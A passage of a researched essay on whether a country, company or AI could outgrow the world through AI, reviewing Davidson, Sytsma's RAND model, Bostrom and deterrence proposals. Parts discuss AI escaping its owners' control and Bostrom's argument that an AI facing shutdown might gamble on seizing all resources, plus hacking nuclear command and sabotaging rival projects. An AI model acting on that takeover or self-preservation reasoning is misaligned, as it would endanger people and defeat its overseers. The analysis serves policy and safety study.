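The example depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. If the United States began with 60% and lost two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world lost half, they would end up equal. The rest of the world might well lose a smaller fraction, since it would keep more of the suppliers.

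Davidson also argues that fast growth would soon make up for the loss. If output doubles every year, recovering from a threefold fall takes about 19 months. But in his equation the growth rate is proportional to output, so the fall would also cut the growth rate to a third, and an economy that had been about to double within a year would need four years to recover. If its rivals had lost as much, they would slow down too and the leader would keep its lead, but the rivals would have more time to respond.

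### Can the others copy the leader?

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can study what it publishes and sells. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks that just by announcing o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's AI and take apart the leader's chips and robots.

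When an American company sells technology to a German one, both gain, and other German companies learn something about how to make it. Neither the buyer nor the seller has to consider how the sale affects America's share of future output. The leading country's government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose money.

Davidson also expects much of the new production to take place abroad. American AI could supply unlimited thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to make robots, which would build the next generation of robots there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

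He concludes that a country could outgrow the world only if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss and made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He can see this happening if a small group used obedient AI systems to seize control of the country. He thinks it more likely that an American-led bloc would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its existing controls on AI chip exports.

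### Does copying speed up too?

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Davidson had overestimated copying. Kokotajlo argued, as he had in his 2019 essay, that leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If China's economy advanced 100 times as fast as normal, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and make their own version. He added that spying would become harder, because AI systems in a data centre would replace the people who now know the secrets.

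Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since someone who copies starts with more clues. The two then realised they had different followers in mind. Davidson was thinking of countries that owned or rented powerful AI, and Kokotajlo of countries that had to rely on human engineers.

The difference is very large if, for example, copying a product normally takes two years and the leader now advances 100 times as fast as before.

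| Speed at which followers copy | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times normal | 10 weeks | 20 |
| 100 times normal | 1 week | 2 |

In every row but the last, followers are further behind than they would be today. In the first row, the product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it.

Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead could keep followers out of the last row. He cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In it, when the leading project is improving its algorithms 100 times as fast as humans could, a project six months behind still does not match the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He conceded that German companies using Chinese AI might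 then be too slow to catch up.

He still saw two ways for them to do so. First, AI software cannot keep improving at that rate forever, and once progress slows, followers will have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still have years of fast growth ahead, they will have time to copy. Second, if several American companies sell the best AI, German companies can rent it and use it to copy American products. An AI company would have good reason to refuse if it developed the products itself, but not if it only sold AI to manufacturers.

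Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to be so fast that the leader would own more than half of the capital that mattered for future growth by the time a rival had AI that was almost as good. He argued that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then noticed that the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would probably catch up quickly, so he had to add the assumption that it would not.

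Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much factories in other countries would matter. Davidson pointed out that what American companies produce in Germany is German output, which the German government can tax. Kokotajlo answered that European colonisers built many factories, mines and railways on other people's land without giving up control of them. Germany would be in a better position than a colony as long as its government could enforce its own laws.

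By the end, the two sides agreed on most of the logic but disagreed about speed. A leader could outgrow the rest of the world if it built more than half of the useful physical capital before others obtained comparable AI. Neither side had much evidence about how long it would take the leader to build that capital or others to obtain comparable AI, and several of the numbers they used came from a scenario.

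### Keeping the lead

Even a share of 99% might be temporary. Davidson notes that technology may eventually reach its limits, at which point the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share even after the others matched its technology. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of that energy, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Claiming space resources is therefore a more plausible way to keep dominance than to gain it.

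A large economy also does not enable a country to control rivals that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. The United States produces about 99.9% of its combined output with North Korea. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A far richer country might develop technology that could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, but using it would be a military act, so the country would no longer be gaining dominance peacefully.

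### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its own research before its rivals do, then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, because AI would do far more of this work than people would.

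The company would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has physical capital worth about $400 trillion, or four times its annual output of $100 trillion. The company could buy only a small fraction of that. In his example, it acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in those nine months, more than everyone else has.

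The result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of world capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

These shares assume that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime. Davidson's own estimate of the doubling time just after AI can do all human work is about a year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion.

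He later decided that the nine months should begin later than he had assumed, when AI software stops improving rapidly. Only then can rivals start to catch up with the company's software, and the company has to be ahead in physical capital before they do. This gives it more time, and better AI with which to design robots. He still thought the company would probably fail, but he was less confident. The most plausible version he could imagine had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that began at a month and kept falling. The doubling time has to fall, since six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks that recent analyses by the researcher Damon Binder show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

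Suppliers would be another obstacle. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large part of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the AI company's rival instead. Kokotajlo thought the AI company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay ASML's suppliers to work for it instead. Davidson answered that ASML had built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient company would need months to replace them, which it could not spare if its monopoly lasted nine months.

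It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors, because a government has to stop thousands of firms from making them. But a company also operates under a government, which would have strong reasons to intervene before the company owned more industrial capacity than any state.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a more detailed model. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Together with ordinary capital, these gaps determine the difference in income per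 head.

Let x be the logarithmic gap between the blocs in AI quality and z the logarithmic gap in AI use, so that zero means the blocs are equal. When there is enough hardware and the leader's initial head start has ended, x changes at the rate ax + βz, and z changes at the rate ρx + cz. If a is negative, the quality gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The coefficient c plays the same role for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The gaps also affect each other through β, which measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ, which measures the extent to which better AI leads to wider use.

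Hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. Sytsma distinguishes four cases, based on whether hardware is scarce and how fast investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | AI quality and use can reinforce each other | Hardware holds back use until the leader's income pays for more |
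| Slow investment | The same conditions lead to divergence, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, use and quality can reinforce one another, with delays |

The gap can keep growing in two main ways. If a is positive, the leader pulls away at the frontier of AI research. If a is negative, the leader can still pull away through accumulation. With enough hardware, this happens when βρ is greater than ac, so that the feedback between quality and use outweighs the follower's copying. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and c are both −0.2, which alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, ac is only 0.04, and the gap grows. When hardware is scarce, accumulation works through reinvestment instead. Higher income pays for hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI and raises income again.

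In Sytsma's model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the size of the initial lead affects only how soon the gap becomes large. The model therefore has no equivalent of the 50% threshold in Davidson's equation, where a larger economy grows faster because it is larger, so the starting share determines who wins.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. About a fifth of the runs converged and the rest diverged, with about half of all runs reaching a 100-fold gap in income per head.

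| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the gap, 1,942 had a positive value of *a*. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and only two through the feedback between quality and use alone, because wider use usually ran into hardware limits. According to Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

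He then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example through controls on chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and use its AI through technical standards and purchasing rules in other countries.

| Policy at full strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
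|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. Without an explosion, force mattered a great deal. At a five-fold gap, weak denial succeeded in 30% of runs and strong denial in 93%.

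### What a 100-fold gap means as a share

Because the gap is in income per head, the leader's share of output also depends on population. If the two blocs have the same number of people, a 100-fold gap gives the leader 99% of their combined output. The share would be much lower if the leader had far fewer people than the other bloc.

| Leader and follower | Ratio of populations | Ratio of outputs | Leader's share |
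|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal blocs | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| United States and China | 1 to 4 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| United States and the rest of the world | 1 to 23 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| A country of 10 million and the rest of the world | 1 to 800 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Sytsma illustrates the 100-fold gap by saying that a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much in a year as the follower produces in ten years. That is true only if the two have equal populations. A small country could reach his benchmark and still be far below Davidson's threshold.

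### Which assumptions drive the results

The most important assumption is the range for a. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs include an intelligence explosion from the start. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would get about a 13% chance of a 100-fold gap from the same simulations, instead of 50%. Gaps this large therefore mostly require an intelligence explosion, although Sytsma writes in the summary that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions".

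The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by the follower. Davidson and Kokotajlo could not settle how much would survive, and if only a twentieth did, the limit would be about 0.1.

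The calculation also seems to overstate how fast large gaps would grow. It estimates a fixed amount of extra progress each year, but the model multiplies the existing gap by a. With a at 0.5, a leader whose AI is 55 times as good as the follower's pulls ahead four times as fast, measured in logarithms, as one whose AI is 2.7 times as good. The evidence on software progress does not support that acceleration.

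Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion for a similar reason. At full strength, the policy lowers a by 0.06, which turns a positive value negative in 12% of draws between 0 and 0.5. That is almost exactly the fraction of runs in which the policy worked. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have appeared much more effective.

The ranges for β and ρ matter more in runs without an explosion. Sytsma had no evidence for either and drew both uniformly from 0 to 1. If copying alone would halve each gap in about five years, βρ only has to exceed 0.02 for the gap to grow while hardware is plentiful, and in about 90% of random draws it does. Hardware limits are much of the reason such leads stay small in the model.

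Sytsma also assumes that a follower copies at the same proportional rate however far behind it is. Followers that are further behind often have more to copy and grow faster, as Japan did after 1950. He notes that allowing for this would make the gap very large but finite in some cases where it would otherwise grow forever. His assumption that AI can fully replace human labour matters less, since he finds that a lasting lead is still possible without it.

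The model has only two blocs, so a follower cannot find allies and no third country can sell to both sides.

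## Which features of the precedents carry over to AI?

AI has something in common with each of the four historical leads. It could raise output across a whole economy, as British machinery and American factories did. Its leading developers are companies, as Standard Oil was. Some people expect it to decide wars, as some once expected the atomic bomb to. How far each precedent applies depends on how an advantage in AI turns into force, how easily others can copy or steal it, who can overrule its holder, whether rivals can detect it in advance, and whether it helps its holder extend it further.

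### Turning an advantage into force

Of the precedents, only the atomic bomb was itself a weapon, but the United States was short of finished bombs, suitable aircraft and trained crews. Britain and the postwar United States had to tax their economies and then build ships or raise armies. Standard Oil had plenty of money but no power to tax or conscript.

Hacking is the most direct way to use AI as a weapon, because a program that finds flaws in other programs is useful as soon as it works. Most other military uses need hardware. If an AI designs a better drone, someone still has to equip a factory, make the drones and train soldiers to use them.

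*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) argues against treating AI as a narrow military advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. It compares AI with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies change to fit them. Inventors had developed the dynamo by 1871 and the steam turbine generator by 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, but its military uses were still spreading in the 1930s. Armed forces used it for wireless, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns, and it helped factories produce more weapons.

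Armed forces gained most from electricity where civilian industry was strong. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of them. Its electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to leave lasting military gaps, because a weaker country cannot simply buy the engineers, suppliers and power stations that its rival's forces rely on. Other scholars had expected these technologies to narrow the gaps, since private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low.

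If this argument is right, a lead in AI would take a long time to become military power but could then be hard to reverse. But the evidence for it is mainly one case study, and electricity may be an unusually slow case. Navies had to rebuild ships to electrify them, whereas modern armed forces already own computers and drones that can run new software. AI could therefore change how armed forces use existing weapons faster than it changes how many weapons a country can make.

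### Copying and theft

Secrets leaked from Britain and Los Alamos, but the leaks did not let followers catch up immediately. Samuel Slater memorized British designs and took them to America, where industry still needed decades to catch up. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of Fat Man, but the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. Much of Standard Oil's advantage, such as its pipelines, was never secret.

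A trained AI model is easier to steal than the technologies in the historical precedents because it is a computer file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies it has the working system as well as the design. The thief still needs chips to run it. If the leader has ten times as many chips, the thief can run only about a tenth as many copies. Theft could therefore eliminate the leader's head start without reducing its share of the world's computing power. The thief would also have to keep stealing newer models, because a stolen model is soon out of date if the leader is improving quickly.

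AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that such a project would be very hard to protect against both hackers and human spies. Kokotajlo thinks secrecy will become easier because AI systems will replace the people who know the secrets. That would remove some potential spies but would not protect the file.

### Who could overrule the leader?

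AI companies are in much the same legal position as Standard Oil was. Their data centres stand on some country's land and draw power from its grid, and the companies depend on its courts to protect their property. A government that felt threatened could regulate them, break them up or take them over.

In 2014 Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor promising AI projects, and perhaps nationalise them, once respected scientists thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be close. He also said states might react too late if officials did not understand the technology, the subject became politically toxic, or industry lobbied against alarm. Standard Oil stayed dominant for two decades under the Sherman Act, so a government can be slow to act even when the facts are public. But nobody could rely on a delay of that length in a fast takeoff.

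If the American or Chinese government held the lead in AI, it would answer to no stronger authority, as was true of the United States when it alone had atomic weapons. Other countries would depend on that government's restraint.

An AI might also stop obeying its owner, a risk with no parallel among the four precedents. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear weapons need human operators, whereas a superintelligence would act autonomously, so the state that built it could lose control of it.

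### Would an AI show the same restraint?

Bostrom gives three reasons why an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than the United States was to use that advantage. The AI might be less averse to risk, it would have no internal factions, and it might lose less by seeking domination.

People and governments usually value the second half of a fortune less than the first. Bostrom gives the example of a state that would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding tenfold. An actor that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent to that gamble, because on average it would end up with the same amount. An AI might value resources in this proportional way.

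Suppose a leader holds a share s of the world's resources and can try to take all of them, with probability p of succeeding and the loss of everything if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should try whenever p is greater than s. If their value to it rises only with the square root of the amount, p has to be greater than √s.

| Share already held | Odds needed if value is proportional | Odds needed if value rises with the square root |
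|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 27% (United States, 1950) | 27% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Risk aversion makes a large difference for a country like the postwar United States. But an actor with a small share has so little to lose that it will accept poor odds even if it is cautious. This is worrying when an AI controls almost nothing and expects its developers to shut it down. The calculation leaves out concern for the people a failed attempt would harm.

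An AI would not necessarily value resources in proportion to their amount, and Bostrom says only that it need not share human caution. Developers might train it to be cautious, or to follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the gain, though they would find it hard to check how reliably it would do so. If people remain in charge, their own fears would still influence their decisions.

An AI adviser might, however, tell them that the odds of success were very good. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be less confused about what would happen if it acted. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani said near-certainty would remain very hard to achieve even if AI made an attack more effective, because nobody can rehearse a first strike or a malware attack on the actual target. An AI acting on its own would have the same problem. If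 the target had 1,000 nuclear warheads ready to use, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 50, as many as the United States had in 1948, and most modern warheads are several times as powerful. Winter-Levy and Lalwani thought hacking was perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, since a bunker 700 metres underground can survive a strike but the networks that connect it to the weapons are vulnerable.

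In Bostrom's argument about factions, which is much like Davidson's about blocs, a majority that seizes power has to fear that a smaller majority within it will do the same. Everyone involved therefore has some reason to uphold rules against seizing power. Dialogue Review applies this to alliances and revolutionary movements, which can split. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem.

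This does not seem to have been why the United States held back after 1945. Truman and his advisers doubted that a surprise attack would be right or would work, but they had little reason to fear a split among themselves.

An AI also might not be united. A system running as a million copies, with different tasks and customers, might not act as one. An AI that built a more capable successor would risk the successor not sharing its goals. Some people would like to encourage such divisions. In a 2007 talk, partly transcribed by a member of KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a large population of AIs and people living under a common constitution. The AIs would police one another, because people would think too slowly to do it.

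Factions would remain in a human organisation that used AI, but they could matter less. Many of the people needed to build and deliver the atomic bomb could have refused to take part or revealed the project. If AI systems did most of the engineering, spying and fighting, a small group of leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate. Perfectly obedient AI could weaken this check on leaders as much as rebellious AI would.

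Where people control the AI, Bostrom's best reason to expect a takeover is that it could do much less harm than one in the past. Conquering the world in the late 1940s would have meant killing millions of people. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone or damaging anything, or could persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. A government that had rejected nuclear war on moral grounds might find this tempting. The reduced harm would matter less to an AI that didn't care about casualties.

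But a bloodless victory requires an enormous lead, and whether anyone would have one is in dispute. With a smaller lead, the leader would still face retaliation, and its own public might object. Dialogue Review suggests that people might accept an all-powerful AI because they seem comfortable with digital monopolies, but the comparison is weak. Americans bought Standard Oil's kerosene for decades and still turned against the company, and people who use a dominant search engine have not agreed to be governed by it.

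### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states may not want to depend on the leader's restraint. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out an alternative. They argued that a state racing for AI dominance endangers all the others, because it could either lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage states from starting one.

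They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They thought a standoff over AI was already developing and wanted states to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres away from cities.

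IAPS's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly argues that an American AI that escaped control could disempower China as well as the United States. For Beijing, that would be no better than the United States gaining a decisive strategic advantage. IAPS expects China to monitor American AI development closely.

No sabotage of this kind stopped either the American or the Soviet bomb. During the war, Germany and Japan did not know how far the Manhattan Project had got, and its main plants, in Tennessee and Washington State, were out of range of their bombers. The Soviet Union knew a good deal through its spies, but it was fighting on the same side and had more to gain from copying the project than from damaging it.

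The United States had a stronger motive to stop the Soviet bomb, but it did not know where to strike, thought it had more time and feared a Soviet advance into western Europe. Covert sabotage was no easier, because American agents had little chance of getting inside the closed cities.

States sabotaged nuclear projects they could find and reach. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, Norway, that produced heavy water for the German nuclear programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. These attacks gained time at most. Germany was far from having a bomb anyway, and Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret programme. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

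AI projects are easier to find than the Soviet reactors were, because large data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. It is much harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing. A better training method might leave no trace outside the company that discovered it, unlike the first Soviet bomb, which left fallout that American aircraft could collect. Critics of the sabotage proposal also object that no clear event shows when ordinary product development has become a bid for dominance.

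IAPS argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, and that the leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI. A rival would have to act before this happened, when the evidence was weakest, because by the time it had proof the leader might be better at sabotage. In Sytsma's simulations, acting early also worked better than waiting, but it still usually failed against an intelligence explosion.

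Another objection is that a leader can recover from sabotage by keeping copies of its weights in several places and spreading training over many sites. Even so, a delay would be valuable if the lead were short. A six-month setback would cancel a six-month lead, but would do little about an advantage that came from owning most of the world's chips.

The most serious objection is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre in either country might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Covert sabotage is safer, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and explaining how an attack would work makes it easier to defend against.

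The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also loose. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side carries out its threat. A state relying on sabotage might have to carry out its threat repeatedly, because its rival would have commercial reasons to keep improving its AI. Sabotage seems more useful for delaying a project than for keeping a stable peace.

### AI as the new electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the best guide to AI is how earlier general-purpose technologies changed the balance between great powers. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb instead suggests a race that one project might win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a new technology through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, as the usual theory holds.

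Adopting a new technology takes time because users have to reorganise. When factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, they saved little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor instead of driving them all through one system of shafts and belts. A country with many ordinary engineers can make such changes faster than one with a few brilliant inventors, so Ding emphasises technical education and professional associations.

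Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain drew ahead because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt machinery for different trades. In the second, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding gives much of the credit to mechanical engineers who spread standardised machine production across American industries. In the third, Japan won large shares of the markets for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people in the 1980s expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American firms and universities spread computing skills more widely. The postwar Soviet Union was also better at innovating than at adopting new technology.

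Japan is the most useful case because the two theories make different predictions about it. But Japan also had a financial crash and an ageing population, and the United States had twice as many people. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of adoption from these other causes. The British record supports part of Ding's argument, though, since Britain's lead kept growing for decades after its machines had spread abroad.

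In a podcast interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that essentially every sector of the economy could use a general-purpose technology. If so, a country's share of the best AI models would be a poor measure of what it stands to gain, and its share of the firms and workers using AI well would be a better one. In 2024, Ding thought the United States was better placed than China because AI skills were spread more widely through the US economy.

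Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, but not a separate species with its own goals. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether simulations and better regulation could shorten that delay.

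They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which matters more for a local takeoff than the speed of adoption does. If many countries and companies can get nearly the best AI, slow adoption may determine which of them gains most, but none of them starts with anything like a monopoly.

### When AI improves AI

The main reply to the electricity comparison is that AI can automate its own research. Electric light let engineers work later, but they still had to design the next generator themselves. IAPS argues that chip production and algorithms could improve by many orders of magnitude, so AI's self-improvement could go very far once it started.

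The delays that Ding, and Kapoor and colleagues, describe are also shortest inside an AI company. Its engineers already work on computers, know the technology and need no regulator's permission to use a new model in their own research. The company could therefore improve its AI many times over while hospitals and factories are still reorganising to use an early version.

Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The result is evidence that those agents could not do whole research projects alone, but it does not measure how much they speed up human researchers. A good deal of AI research is also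 easy to check, such as making a model train faster.

Self-reinforcing growth is not unusual. KatjaGrace asked the reading group why intelligence should explode when people have always been able to invest money to make more money, and their returns grow steadily. One member answered that modern growth looks steady only to people living in it and would have looked explosive in earlier times. Another compared a superintelligence to a large island whose internal trade outsiders cannot see. The island comparison better explains a local takeoff, because an AI company could privately put its improvements straight back into its own research, whereas an investor mostly buys into businesses that other people can also buy into.

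The historical leads reinforced themselves less than an AI lead might. British machines helped make more machines, but other countries could buy them too. Standard Oil's large shipments earned it better freight terms, which helped it buy more refineries until few were left to buy. American companies reinvested their profits after 1945, yet western Europe and Japan grew faster. Having one atomic bomb did not make it easier to build the next.

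AI would be an exception only if the leading project's own AI did much of the work of improving it. Katja Grace points out that most of a project's early improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If several companies automate their research within a few months of each other, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could produce a fast global takeoff instead of a local one.

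Electricity remains a good guide to how AI might make a country rich, because that takes millions of users, but not to a takeover by hacking, persuasion or new weapons, which might require only a few data centres and far fewer people.

| Lead | Turns into force | Others can copy or steal it | Answers to a stronger authority | Rivals can see it and act | Helps produce more of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
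| Industrial Britain | Through taxes and shipyards, over years | Machines easily, whole industries over decades | No | Yes, with decades to respond | Yes, but the gains spread abroad |
| Standard Oil | No | Refineries easily, pipelines with difficulty | Yes | Yes, and so could governments | Yes, within one market |
| United States economy after 1945 | Yes, after mobilisation | Yes, often with American help | No | Yes, but few could match it soon | Somewhat, though allies grew faster |
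| American atomic monopoly | Directly, but with few bombs and bombers | Yes, in four years with the help of spies | No | Yes, by building their own bombs | No |
| AI leader | Quickly in hacking, more slowly through factories | Model files easily, computing power slowly | A company does, a great power does not, and an AI might escape control | Data centres are visible, software progress much less so | Possibly far more than any of the others |

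## How do today's AI leaders compare with the historical shares?

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, a larger share than Britain had of coal or iron. The developer that used the most computing power at the end of 2025 had only about a tenth of the world total, and the one with the highest revenue in late 2026 had revenue equal to less than a thousandth of world output.

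### Countries

| Share of world total | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates, 2025 | 26% | 17% | 18% |
| Output at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 15% | 20% | 14% |
| AI computing power, by location | about 75% | about 15% | about 5% |

The output figures are International Monetary Fund estimates, and those for Europe cover the European Union. The American and Chinese shares of computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The European share comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

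Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. That leaves at most 29% for everyone else, including other American companies, so China's share must be well below that. Ownership is only a rough guide to location, partly because American companies also own data centres abroad.

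In AI computing, the United States meets the British benchmark for coal and iron. It has about three times as much computing capacity as the rest of the world combined, the same ratio Standard Oil had to the rest of American refining in 1884. Its share of total world output, however, is well below its level after World War II. At purchasing power parity, that share fell from 27% in 1950 to 15% today, and at market exchange rates it fell from about 40% in 1960 to 26%.

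China has more than twice Britain's peak share of world output. According to World Bank figures, it makes about 28% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with Britain's 23% in 1880. Both China and Europe fall far short in computing power.

Computing power is only one input to AI, and the United States has a small lead or none in some others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and Chinese organisations employ 37% of the world's top AI researchers, while American ones employ 32%. American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, but that comparison leaves out Chinese government money.

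The United States also ranked only 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. If Jeffrey Ding is right that widespread adoption matters most, this is a bad sign for the United States, though the ranking treats a person who tried a chatbot once the same as a company that runs on AI. The White House wants to build American dominance partly through technology exports. Exports would earn money and make some customers dependent, but British machinery exports also helped other countries industrialise.

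### The American-led bloc

By Tom Davidson's figures, the United States and the allies he lists produced just over half of world output. Using the IMF's figure for the European Union, which is higher than his, their share is about 54% at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity it is little more than a third, whereas a similar group had 60% in 1950.

The bloc therefore meets the 50% threshold on one measure but falls far short on the other. Purchasing power parity seems the better measure, because Davidson's threshold concerns a bloc that stops trading with everyone else and has to rely on what it can make itself. The bloc has at least 80% of AI computing, but it would need many more factories and power stations to turn that into a similar share of output.

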